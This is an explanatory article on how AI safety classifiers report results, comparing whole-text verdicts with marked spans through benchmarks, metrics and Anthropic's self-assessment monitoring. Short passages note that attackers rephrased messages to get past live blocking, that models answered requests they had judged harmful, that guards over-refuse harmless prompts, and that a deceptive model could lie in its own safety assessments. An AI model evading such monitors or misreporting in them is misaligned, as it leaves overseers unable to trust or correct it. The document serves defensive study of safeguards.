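# Whole-text verdicts and marked spans as output formats for AI safety classifiers

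## What a safety classifier reports, and the forms its report can take

A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and reports whether it breaks a policy. The policy is a written list of what the system's operator does not allow, such as instructions for violence or help with breaking into accounts. The classifier only reports, and another part of the system, or a person, acts on the report.

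Most safety classifiers report a verdict, which is one label for the whole text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Others mark the words that break the policy as spans, which are continuous stretches of text. The format determines what the surrounding software can do next, what a human reviewer sees, and what is on record when someone later asks why the system acted as it did.

### Where the classifier sits and who uses its output

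*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of current guards by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes two usual places for a classifier. An input guard checks the user's message before the main model answers. It can block an attempted jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) and avoid running the main model. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, and catches harmful replies to innocent-looking requests. One classifier can do both jobs in a single call, and some products screen only one side. An input check can often run alongside the main model, but the system may have to hold back text until an output check finishes.

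A classifier can also run later, over stored logs, where the text under review is much longer than one message. The AI company Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its model Fable 5, and its scheme for business customers analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials.

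An automatic rule is often the first to act on the report. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation. If one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the main model's prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Human reviewers use the report next. In Anthropic's business scheme, flags go to the customer's own staff, who can confirm misuse and clear false alarms. Last, and sometimes months later, an auditor may want to know whether a decision followed the policy. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's free moderation service, covers all three uses. It advises developers to use the overall flag for a first decision, then the categories and scores for logging, audit trails and human-review queues. It also tells them to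 treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

An automatic rule can work with a single yes or no, but a person reviewing four hundred flagged messages would like to know which part of each message to look at.

### One message in every format

Take a message to a shop's customer-service chatbot:

> My card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111, please refund it. Also, how do I read my ex's email without her knowing?

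The card number is sensitive, but the request around it is ordinary. The user did nothing wrong by typing the number, though the shop may not want it in its logs. In the question about the ex, the user asks for help getting into another person's account. The table shows the report on this message in each format. The entries, including the score, are invented for illustration.

| Format | Report on the message |
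|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | unsafe |
| Verdict with categories | unsafe: non-violent illegal acts |
| Score with a threshold | 0.83, which is unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and safe at 0.9 |
| Sentence labels | sentence 1 safe, sentence 2 unsafe |
| Token labels (BIO) | 4111/B-ACCOUNT 1111/I-ACCOUNT 1111/I-ACCOUNT 1111/I-ACCOUNT … read/B-INTRUSION my/I-INTRUSION ex/I-INTRUSION 's/I-INTRUSION email/I-INTRUSION without/I-INTRUSION her/I-INTRUSION knowing/I-INTRUSION, and O for every other token |
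| Labelled spans | ACCOUNT, 18 to 37, "4111 1111 1111 1111"; INTRUSION, 72 to 110, "read my ex's email without her knowing" |
| Nested spans | the same two spans, plus TARGET, 77 to 82, "my ex" |

The bare verdict does not show which half of the message caused the trouble, but categories narrow it down. Meta's Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes from a list of 14 hazards. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which gives many different guards a common interface, gets neither a score nor spans from it, according to the library's documentation page *Llama Guard*. The category in the table comes from the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a family of guards for prompts and responses. That policy puts hacking under "non-violent illegal acts". Its category for personal information covers unauthorised disclosure, but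 this user is disclosing their own number. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies.

A score lets the operator decide what to flag, at least in principle. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's current moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. In OpenAI's example of a frame from a war film, the model scores violence at 0.86 and flags it, but scores graphic violence at 0.38 and does not flag it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which uses the highest category score as its single measure of harm, notes that OpenAI does not expose the threshold that turns scores into flags. Developers can set their own thresholds, but OpenAI warns that these may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

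Some classifiers produce scores that leave little room to adjust a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in writing first. The label-only guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.3 percent. The reasoning guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, and when it was allowed to flag only one percent of harmless texts, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. Guards in production run at similarly low false-alarm rates, so a score between 0 and 1 may not provide a usable threshold.

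Sentence labels are the coarsest way of marking where a problem lies. In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a language model tags each sentence of an AI model's written reasoning with a behaviour, such as looking for a harmless reading of a harmful request. In the shop message, the sentence break happens to fall in the right place. If the user had typed a comma instead of a full stop after "refund it", one label would have covered everything.

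Token labels apply to individual words. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit; here, each word, punctuation mark and possessive 's is one token. The labelling scheme comes from named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a well-known competition in that task, gives a sample sentence in which "Ekeus" is a person, "U.N." an organisation and "Baghdad" a location. The BIO scheme labels the first token of each name B for beginning, the rest of the name I for inside, and everything else O for outside.

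Ramshaw and Marcus introduced the three tags in 1995, in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, to find simple noun phrases. They argued that brackets around phrases must pair up correctly, whereas software can turn any sequence of tags into a valid set of phrases. The B tag separates phrases that touch. In the words "in Hong Kong Monday", an example from Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra's *Representing Text Chunks*, "Hong Kong" and "Monday" are separate phrases that would merge without a B on "Monday". Ramshaw and Marcus used B only in such cases, but the convention now is to put it on the first word of every phrase. Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra tried seven ways of writing down the same phrases and found no significant difference in accuracy.

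A span list carries the same information in a form that other software can use directly. *Types*, also from the any-guardrail documentation, defines a span as a start, an end and, optionally, the text, a label and a score. Positions are counted in characters from zero, and the end is the position just after the last character. In the model card for Privacy Filter, its detector of personal data, OpenAI (2026) gives the name "Ben Morgan" at the start of a sentence as 0 to 10. Privacy Filter should mark the card number in the shop message, because its label for account numbers covers credit cards, but it has no label for the question about the ex. OpenAI leaves the surrounding system to mask the marked text, send it for review or raise an alert.

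Span lists can also represent one span inside another by giving each its own entry. Plain BIO labels cannot do this because they allow only one label per token. In the table's last row, "my ex" is the target of the intrusion and sits inside the longer span, so "my" and "ex" each need two labels. *Nested Named Entity Recognition as Single-Pass Sequence Labeling* (2025) gives the textbook example, "president of the US", in which the description of a person contains a place.

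Classifiers for harmful content usually report a verdict today. *Taxonomy*, the list of terms for the any-guardrail library, includes six output forms: a yes/no verdict, scores or verdicts for several categories, a verdict from a fixed list of hazards, a risk score, a judge's score against a rubric, and spans. *Guardrails*, the library's catalogue, describes 17 entries under content safety and mentions spans for one. The library's detectors of personal data and of hallucination (statements that the model's source material does not support) both produce spans.

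### From spans to a verdict, and the way back

Turning spans into a verdict takes one line of code. Under the any-span rule, a text is unsafe if the detector finds at least one harmful span in it, and otherwise safe. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for catching AI answers that misreport what a software tool returned, follows this rule, so the correct output for a faithful answer is an empty list of spans. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) score each token as a model writes and cut the answer off as soon as one score passes a threshold. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, which documents the token-by-token version of Qwen's guard, describes a similar method that uses severity levels. The software joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans and gives the whole text the worst severity found in it.

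The operator has to specify which labels count as "harmful" under the rule and which only call for masking. If the user had sent only the refund request, the card number would still produce an ACCOUNT span, and a rule that counted every label would classify an ordinary customer's message as unsafe. A single span wrongly marked as harmful is also enough to make the verdict for the whole text "unsafe".

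Recovering spans from a verdict is much harder. A "safe" verdict means that no tokens are marked harmful, but an "unsafe" verdict means only that at least one is. The shop message has 27 tokens, so there are 2²⁷ − 1 ways to mark at least one of them, about 134 million, all consistent with "unsafe". Choosing among them requires more information. People can mark the words by hand, but Fang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive and inherently subjective, because whether a token is harmful often depends on distant context. Engineers can instead examine the classifier's internal activity. Fang and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that were more active on unsafe texts than on safe ones, then tracked those features token by token. Their method needed labels only for whole texts, but it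 also needed access to a model's internals, which a customer of a hosted moderation service does not have.

A guard that classifies individual tokens may still not produce spans where an operator wants them. Qwen3Guard's streaming version classifies the model's response token by token, but it classifies the user's prompt as a whole. If the shop message were sent as a prompt, it would get a verdict but no spans.

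The other conversions also lose information in one direction. A threshold turns a score into a verdict, but the score can't be recovered from the verdict. Software turns token labels into spans by joining neighbouring tokens. *LettuceDetect* (2025), a hallucination detector, joins those with a probability above 0.5. Spans can be converted back to BIO labels only if none are nested.

### Counting the errors

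Every output format can be reduced to a verdict, so comparisons between guards usually use verdicts. Artificial Analysis let each guard answer in its native format, then converted every answer to safe or unsafe before scoring it. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 messages, of which 70 are harmful. This is about the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a test set of real messages to a public chatbot.

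| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Harmless | 24 | 906 | 930 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 56 of 80, or 70 percent. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, 56 of 70, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 24 of 930, or 2.6 percent. Many benchmarks report only F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is about 75 percent here.

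Precision depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If half the messages in the test set were harmful, the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision of about 97 percent instead of 70. A classifier can therefore look excellent on a balanced benchmark and still fill a review queue with harmless messages when harmful ones are rare.

Over-refusal means blocking or refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. "How do I stop my ex from reading my email without my knowing?" shares most of its words with the question in the shop message, but the writer wants protection against the act. XSTest, a hand-built test set, has 250 safe prompts like this, full of words that often appear in unsafe requests. Mozilla.ai measured a false-positive rate of 2.8 percent for Llama Guard on XSTest, which would be 7 prompts out of 250. On OR-Bench,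 another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the rate was 12.6 percent. A false positive becomes an over-refusal only when the system blocks the request. If the system sends the flag to a reviewer instead, the error takes up the reviewer's time.

The policy behind a benchmark also affects these figures. Qwen's team scored its largest guard twice without changing the model, once counting "controversial" as unsafe and once counting it as safe. On ToxicChat, F1 was 82.8 when "controversial" counted as safe and 68.9 when it counted as unsafe. On Aegis, another set of prompts, F1 was higher when it counted as unsafe, at 91.4 against 76.0.

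### The positions and the questions between them

Some argue that a safety classifier should give a single verdict on the whole text, because what makes a message harmful is usually its overall meaning and purpose. Others argue that it should mark the offending spans, because people and software can check a mark and act on it, and the verdict then follows from the marks without extra work. Intermediate designs update the verdict with each token as the text arrives, or give a verdict and attach spans to it.

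The choice between whole-text verdicts and marked spans raises six questions. Is harm found in particular words, or only in the message as a whole? Which format produces fewer mistakes on the same texts? Does a marked span show what led the classifier to its decision, or only words that look like a good reason for it? Do marked spans help human reviewers judge texts correctly, or lead them to accept the classifier's mistakes? Should the shop's chatbot remove the question about the ex and process the refund, or refuse the whole message? If the user appeals, what can an auditor check in the classifier's record?

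## The case for one verdict on the whole text

The main argument for a single verdict is that most of what an operator's policy forbids is conduct, such as building a weapon, breaking into an account or harassing someone. Whether a message is part of such conduct depends on what the writer is asking for and why, which have to be judged from the whole request. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy of this kind for its June 2026 comparison of guards. It separates a request for help with harm from a "benign mention", where someone raises a sensitive topic for education, news, fiction or defence. For example, "How do I build a pipe bomb?" breaks the policy and "What were the deadliest terrorist attacks in history?" does not, although the second question uses more violent words. A harmful request can also use only ordinary words, as in the shop message's "read my ex's email without her knowing".

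The argument is weaker for another part of the same policy, which covers messages that themselves contain harmful content, because a threat or a stranger's home address is in particular words, whatever else the message is about.

A single verdict also fits the software's next decision, which is whether to let a message through, block it or send it to a person. A list of marked spans would have to be turned into one of those choices, so it makes sense to train the classifier on the choice itself. Masking a card number is an exception, because the software needs to know where the number is. Large reviews of old traffic also start with a choice about whole texts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors generated those chats under a setting that also switched off logging, and Anthropic later ran its model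 Claude Sonnet 5 over the human side of the conversations. Nobody can read 133 million exchanges, so reviewers first need to know which transcripts to open.

### Labels for whole texts

Training data is easier to collect for verdicts than for spans. Someone labelling a whole text answers one question, while someone marking spans must also decide where each span begins and ends. Suppose three people label the shop message. The first marks "read my ex's email", the second marks "without her knowing", and the third marks the full phrase. All three agree that the message is unsafe, but they disagree on the spans. Intersection over union measures span agreement as the number of tokens both people marked divided by the number either marked. It is 5/8 for the first and third people, and zero for the first and second. Two people who mark identical spans always give the same verdict, so raw agreement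 on verdicts can't be lower than exact agreement on spans.

Developers can also produce whole-text labels in bulk. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) describe a family of small safety classifiers built around a taxonomy of 996 labels. They had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each label, then rewrote prompts to evade existing safety models and asked a panel of three language models whether each one was still unsafe. The largest training file, which also includes generated responses, translations and public datasets, holds 1.1 million examples. A panel can settle a yes-or-no question by voting, but if its members marked spans, it would need another rule to merge three different sets of boundaries.

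Inexpensive labels can still be wrong. Stepanov and Smechov warn that the models that write and judge the examples may pass on their own biases, and that people can reasonably disagree about quoted harmful content or educational discussion of dangerous topics. With a whole-text label, people don't have to agree on where a violation starts and ends, but they can still disagree about whether the text breaks the policy.

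### Reading the score from the first token

Stepanov and Smechov credit Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, with starting the current generation of guards. Meta's researchers made it by training Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), further on safety data sorted into six categories. Llama Guard is a generative classifier, meaning it writes its verdict as text.

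The software first puts the policy, the conversation and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" into one prompt. The model processes all of it and then, as it does before writing any token, assigns a raw number called a logit to every token it could write next. A higher logit means a more probable token. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and v is the logit for "safe", the score is

s = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ)

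and the text is unsafe if s ≥ τ, where τ is the operator's threshold. Logits of 2.0 and 0.4 would give the shop message its score of 0.83. The model may go on to write category codes, but the score comes from the first verdict token. By then the model has processed the entire text, so a phrase at the end can change how the beginning counts.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed in 2024 and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the reply is harmful. The refusal verdict lets an operator separate harmful requests that the main model refused from those it answered. The institute trained WildGuard on 92,000 labelled examples, which include both plain requests and jailbreaks, and both refusals and compliant answers. Its standard prompt, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, contains no policy. WildGuard learned its policy from the training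 labels, so operators can't change the rules by editing a list in the prompt, as they can with Llama Guard.

A single score makes the false-positive rate easy to set. An operator can collect 10,000 harmless messages from its own traffic, score them, and set τ to the hundredth-highest score. If there are no ties, the classifier flags exactly 1 percent of those messages and should flag about 1 percent of similar ones later. If customers complain about false positives, the operator can raise τ without retraining the classifier.

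Under the any-span rule, the false-positive rate also depends on length. Suppose a span detector wrongly marks one harmless sentence in a thousand, and its errors are independent. It will flag 0.1 percent of harmless one-sentence messages but about 9.5 percent of harmless transcripts with a hundred sentences. The operator could correct for this by setting a threshold on the highest span score in each text, but that is a score for the whole text. Neither threshold would help much with a guard whose scores cluster at zero and one, like the reasoning guard described earlier.

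### Scoring every category at once

A generative guard generates its answer one token at a time. An encoder is a language model that turns each token into a vector instead of generating text. The vector is a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, based on the words both before and after it.

Opir uses an encoder. The software feeds in the text together with the names of the candidate categories, and the encoder returns vectors h₁ to hₙ for the n tokens of the text. Opir then pools them, which here means taking their average:

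z = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

Each category k has a vector of its own, cₖ. A small scoring function g compares it with the text and gives a raw score aₖ = g(z, cₖ), which becomes a probability:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aₖ))

The classifier reports category k if pₖ ≥ τ. Each category gets its own probability, so one message can count as both fraud and a breach of privacy. For the safe-or-unsafe decision, Opir chooses whichever label scores higher. This design does not produce spans because, after averaging, the scoring function receives only z, which doesn't record how much each token contributed.

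Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) make the bluntest case for this approach in *GLiGuard*. They argue that today's large guards turn "what is fundamentally a classification problem" into text generation, using billions of parameters and taking longer to produce longer answers. Their guard, released in May 2026 by the company Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion parameters. The designers based it on GLiNER, a model that marks the spans where names appear in a text, but kept only the classification side of that method.

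GLiGuard replaces the averaging step with a marker token in front of each label. The encoder computes each marker's vector eₖ from the whole text, and a small network ψ turns that vector into a raw score, aₖ = ψ(eₖ). The formula for pₖ is the same for harm categories and jailbreak strategies, with τ fixed at 0.5. One pass can assess prompt safety, response safety, refusal, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies.

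Zaratiana and colleagues tested GLiGuard against six generative guards on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses. Stepanov and Smechov later ran several of the same guards on 12 datasets they chose themselves. The table gives average F1 in percent.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Prompts, Zaratiana and colleagues | Responses, Zaratiana and colleagues | Stepanov and Smechov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
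| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 69.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 76.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4 | 69.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5 | 70.8 | not tested |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6 | 66.5 | not tested |

GLiGuard roughly matches WildGuard, a model more than twenty times its size, in the first test but scores more than seven points lower in the second. Both teams were testing their own product against rivals, and Stepanov and Smechov trained Opir partly on data from two of the benchmark families they used. That overlap could inflate Opir's scores, but it doesn't explain why GLiGuard did worse than WildGuard. The comparison evidently depends a good deal on the choice of datasets, and the small encoder equals the large guards only on some of them.

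The speed advantage is better supported, though its size varies. Zaratiana and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds for GLiGuard and 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on a text of 64 tokens, and 73 and 486 at 1,024 tokens. On a different setup, Stepanov and Smechov measured 29 and 91 at the longer length, which is a threefold gap instead of nearly sevenfold. Part of the delay comes from how much text a guard generates. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which outputs a single "Yes" or "No", took 85 milliseconds at 64 tokens, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 421.

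GLiGuard's errors also qualify the argument from meaning. A whole-text format allows a classifier to use the context, but the classifier can still react to a few words. On XSTest, which is built around harmless prompts with alarming words, GLiGuard scored 74.3 on responses, while WildGuard scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems they still have to fix.

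Each extra label that can mark a text unsafe adds another chance of a false alarm, with or without spans. GLiGuard calls a prompt unsafe if it predicts either an unsafe label or any harm category, which resembles the any-span rule. Adding the category rule raised F1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 95.8 to 99.0, but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation set from 73.0 to 69.0. Letting the jailbreak labels trigger the verdict as well lowered F1 on the moderation set to 66.9.

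### What the June 2026 comparison tested

Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Each guard classified the same 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The headline figure is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so the much larger ToxicChat does not dominate. The testers ran the specialist guards as their makers recommend. Where a guard expects the operator to supply a policy, they wrote one broad policy for it and used it on all three datasets. They also tested two general-purpose models, given a short instruction to classify, as an exploratory baseline.

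Every guard judged the prompt as a whole, so the comparison can't show that verdicts are more accurate than spans, but it does show how an operator chooses among verdict classifiers. Some guards caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no guard is best for every product. It recommends favouring fewer false alarms for consumer chat and fewer misses for child safety or clinical tools. The test left out the assistant's replies, and Artificial Analysis lists multi-turn conversations and tool use as the next things to measure.

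General-purpose models may be strong competitors in such tests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared specialised monitoring products with general models that were only asked whether a question was "harmful or not". The general models did much better. Some products caught almost nothing when testers asked harmful questions directly or encoded them in base64, which turns text into letters and digits and leaves no readable phrase to mark. The models tested include Claude 3.7, which is several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

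The same study found that the general models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large. A model can therefore be better at recognising harmful requests than at refusing them, and a developer can use this by asking for the judgement separately.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation as a whole right after it replies. The software appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation, and Claude returns a compact record. The record states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also includes one sentence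 on what led to the assessment.

The check takes little extra computation because the server still holds the KV cache, the intermediate results from processing the conversation, and Claude has to write only a few more tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the added computation at under 2 percent. A separate classifier that rereads long conversations along with the full rules can take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

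According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the skill in two stages. In the first, Claude learned from example assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote after studying the safety rules. Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the user's messages or Claude's own replies, so that it would not pick up harmful behaviour from the conversations. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward a valid format, the right flag, category, subcategory and refusal label, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

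On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they do not count harm that both models miss. Across four model sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest model to 96 percent for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, recall on the missing type hardly fell, staying at 80 percent or more for fraud, so the model was evidently not just matching patterns from its training examples.

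If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the system would correctly flag 780 conversations in a million and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be right. The priority score helps narrow these down. 凤凰网 reports that every night Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. The system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also led the company to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance-and-investment scams.

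Anthropic uses the verdicts for later review, not to block replies. When it tried live blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, because attackers could see which message was blocked and rephrase it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the related objection that self-assessment relies on the same model recognizing a manipulation that has just worked on it. A separate guard may understand less, but it was not part of the conversation that persuaded the main model to help. O'Shei expects businesses to keep both kinds of check. The news report also raises a longer-term worry that a model which had learned to deceive users could lie in its assessments too.

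Self-assessment explains a flag in a sentence instead of marking the passage, as a span detector would. For the shop message, the sentence might be "The user asks how to read a former partner's email without her knowledge." A reviewer would find the passage at once in a message that short, but would have to search for it in a coding session that ran all day, and software that masks passages would have no start or end position to use. However, the sentence can also give a reason that doesn't appear in the conversation. For customers who test software for security flaws, Anthropic lets an administrator add a list of approved targets to the instruction. Claude then flags only attacks on other systems, so the reason for a flag may be that the target is not on the list.

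## The case for marking the offending spans

A reviewer who doubts Claude's one-sentence assessment of a long conversation has to find the passage that prompted it. A span detector marks that passage, so a review screen can open there. People who favour spans argue that knowing where the problem is makes most of an operator's work easier.

### What a position makes possible

Marked spans make a classifier's mistakes easier to diagnose. Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) point out in *ToxiSpanSE* that general toxicity detectors do poorly on code review comments, where "kill" and "dead" often refer to programs. Suppose a detector flags a forty-line comment that contains "kill the process before you restart". If it marks "kill", the developer can see the error at once instead of having to guess what triggered the verdict.

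Other people can also check a marked span. Software can cut the INTRUSION span, characters 72 to 110, out of the stored shop message and confirm that it matches the recorded quotation. A person can then compare those words with the policy's rule on hacking and agree or disagree with the mark. With only a verdict, that person has to judge the whole message and guess which part triggered the flag.

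Marking spans also makes it possible to remove only the offending text. The shop can mask the card number and still process the refund. With only a verdict on the whole message, it would have to either store the number or turn the customer away.

The case for marking spans gets stronger as texts get longer. Sarker and colleagues complain that earlier tools for code review label a whole paragraph toxic because of one sentence, which a moderator then has to find. A violation can also be harder to detect in a long text. Opir scores the average of all the token vectors, so a ten-token request in a 2,000-token document contributes half a percent of that average. The encoder can partly offset this by carrying information about the request into other tokens' vectors, but a detector that scores each part separately doesn't have to rely on that.

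Long texts are a problem for spans too, because each extra sentence is another chance of a false mark. This matters less where a person reviews the flags, because the reviewer can dismiss a false mark after reading one sentence, while a false verdict on a hundred-sentence transcript may mean reading all hundred. But if software blocks the text automatically, the user is blocked either way.

### From names to toxic comments

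Software was marking spans of text long before anyone built a safety classifier for a chatbot. In 1995 the sixth Message Understanding Conference, a competition funded by the US government, asked entrants to mark the names of people, organisations and places in news articles. This task, called named-entity recognition, has been standard ever since.

Hospitals took up span marking so they could share patient records with researchers. Under US privacy rules, one way to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and exact dates. A whole-text verdict wouldn't show the hospital what to delete, and it would nearly always be "yes", because almost every record names its patient.

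*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of having annotators mark their reasons to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who in 2007 asked people to highlight the passages that supported their label for a text. These highlights, called rationales, helped to train a better classifier of positive and negative opinions.

HateXplain applied rationales to hate speech. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three paid online workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked between five and six tokens per post on average, while the average post in the dataset has 23.

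Mathew and colleagues then trained classifiers with and without the highlights. The highlights taught a model which words to give the most weight. They raised the accuracy of BERT, a widely used encoder, only from 69.0 to 69.8 percent. BERT's score for separating toxic from normal posts that mention the same community improved more, from 0.762 to 0.807, where 1 is perfect. The highlights therefore made the model less likely to treat the name of a group as evidence of hate.

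The largest test of span detection on harmful text came a year later, at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) describe its Toxic Spans dataset in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*. From more than two million comments on a defunct commenting platform, they took about 30,000 that most raters had already called toxic. Up to seven new raters per comment highlighted the word sequences that made it toxic. They could also tick a box if the comment wasn't toxic or if the whole comment deserved marking. The finished dataset has 10,629 comments, some with no markable span.

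The organisers merged the raters' marks by majority vote on each character. For the shop message, which three people marked differently, this rule would keep the full phrase because two of the three marked each word.

Ninety-one teams submitted valid predictions. The organisers compared the characters each system marked with the raters' merged marks, calculated F1 for each comment and averaged the results. If the raters marked "stupid" and a system marked "stupid people", precision would be 6/13, recall 1 and F1 about 63 percent.

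The winning team, HITSZ-HLT, scored 70.83 percent with three systems built on BERT. Two gave each word a BIO label, and the third predicted where spans start and end. The team marked a character if at least two of the three systems did. The runner-up, S-NLP, scored 70.77 percent. It first trained an encoder to separate toxic from harmless comments, then retrained it to find spans. It also used the resulting model to mark 30,000 more comments, trained another model on them, and kept only the characters that both of its components marked.

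These scores look less impressive next to the simplest alternative, a list of words that often appear inside toxic spans in the training data and rarely outside them. The list scored 64.98 percent and had higher precision than the winner. Most marked spans were single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent. The competition showed that software can locate insults, but it gives much weaker evidence that software can locate requests like the one in the shop message, where every word is ordinary. Every comment had been judged toxic beforehand, so the systems never had to pick out a few harmful comments from many harmless ones.

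One of the organisers worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Perspective can also score parts of a comment if a developer sets an option called spanAnnotations. Google's *Class SpanScore* describes a record with a start, an end and a score. If the positions are missing, the score applies to the full text, so the same record type covers both formats. According to Google's description of the option, Perspective returns scores for parts only if the underlying model can produce them.

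Jigsaw will run Perspective API until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research. It also criticises the practice of updating the model without version numbers, which makes it hard to tell which model produced an old score.

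### Labelling each token

The most direct way to obtain spans is to train a model on text that people have marked. The classifier uses an encoder, as Opir does, but keeps the token vectors separate instead of averaging them. In *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) add one small layer that converts each vector into two raw scores, one for "toxic" and one for "not toxic". A BIO labeller does the same with more labels. The software then converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one for each token.

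Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

where the sum runs over the tokens t = 1 to n, yₜ is the label that people gave to token t, and pₜ(yₜ) is the probability the model assigned to that label. If people marked "read" as B-INTRUSION and the model gave that label a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.30. Every token contributes, so one marked message corrects the model in many places at once.

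When the trained model runs, the software takes the most probable label for each token and joins neighbouring marked tokens into spans. Choosing labels one by one can produce impossible sequences, such as an "inside" label with no "beginning" label before it. Many teams therefore added a conditional random field, a layer that also scores each pair of neighbouring labels and picks the highest-scoring sequence. The winning team used one, but Ranasinghe and colleagues found that it made no significant difference.

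Another version predicts only the two ends of a span. The model scores each token as a possible start and as a possible end, and the software looks for the best pairs. Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, compared both approaches on three encoders. Token labelling scored between 67.8 and 68.6 percent, and start-and-end prediction between 65.6 and 66.7. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that, in the winning team's results, predicting the ends worked slightly better on comments with one span and labelling tokens was clearly better on comments with several, which may be why combining them helped.

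### Scoring candidate spans against labels

A token labeller can assign only the labels it was trained on. But GLiNER, the name-finding model that GLiGuard's designers started from, takes its labels as ordinary words when it is run (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023, *GLiNER*).

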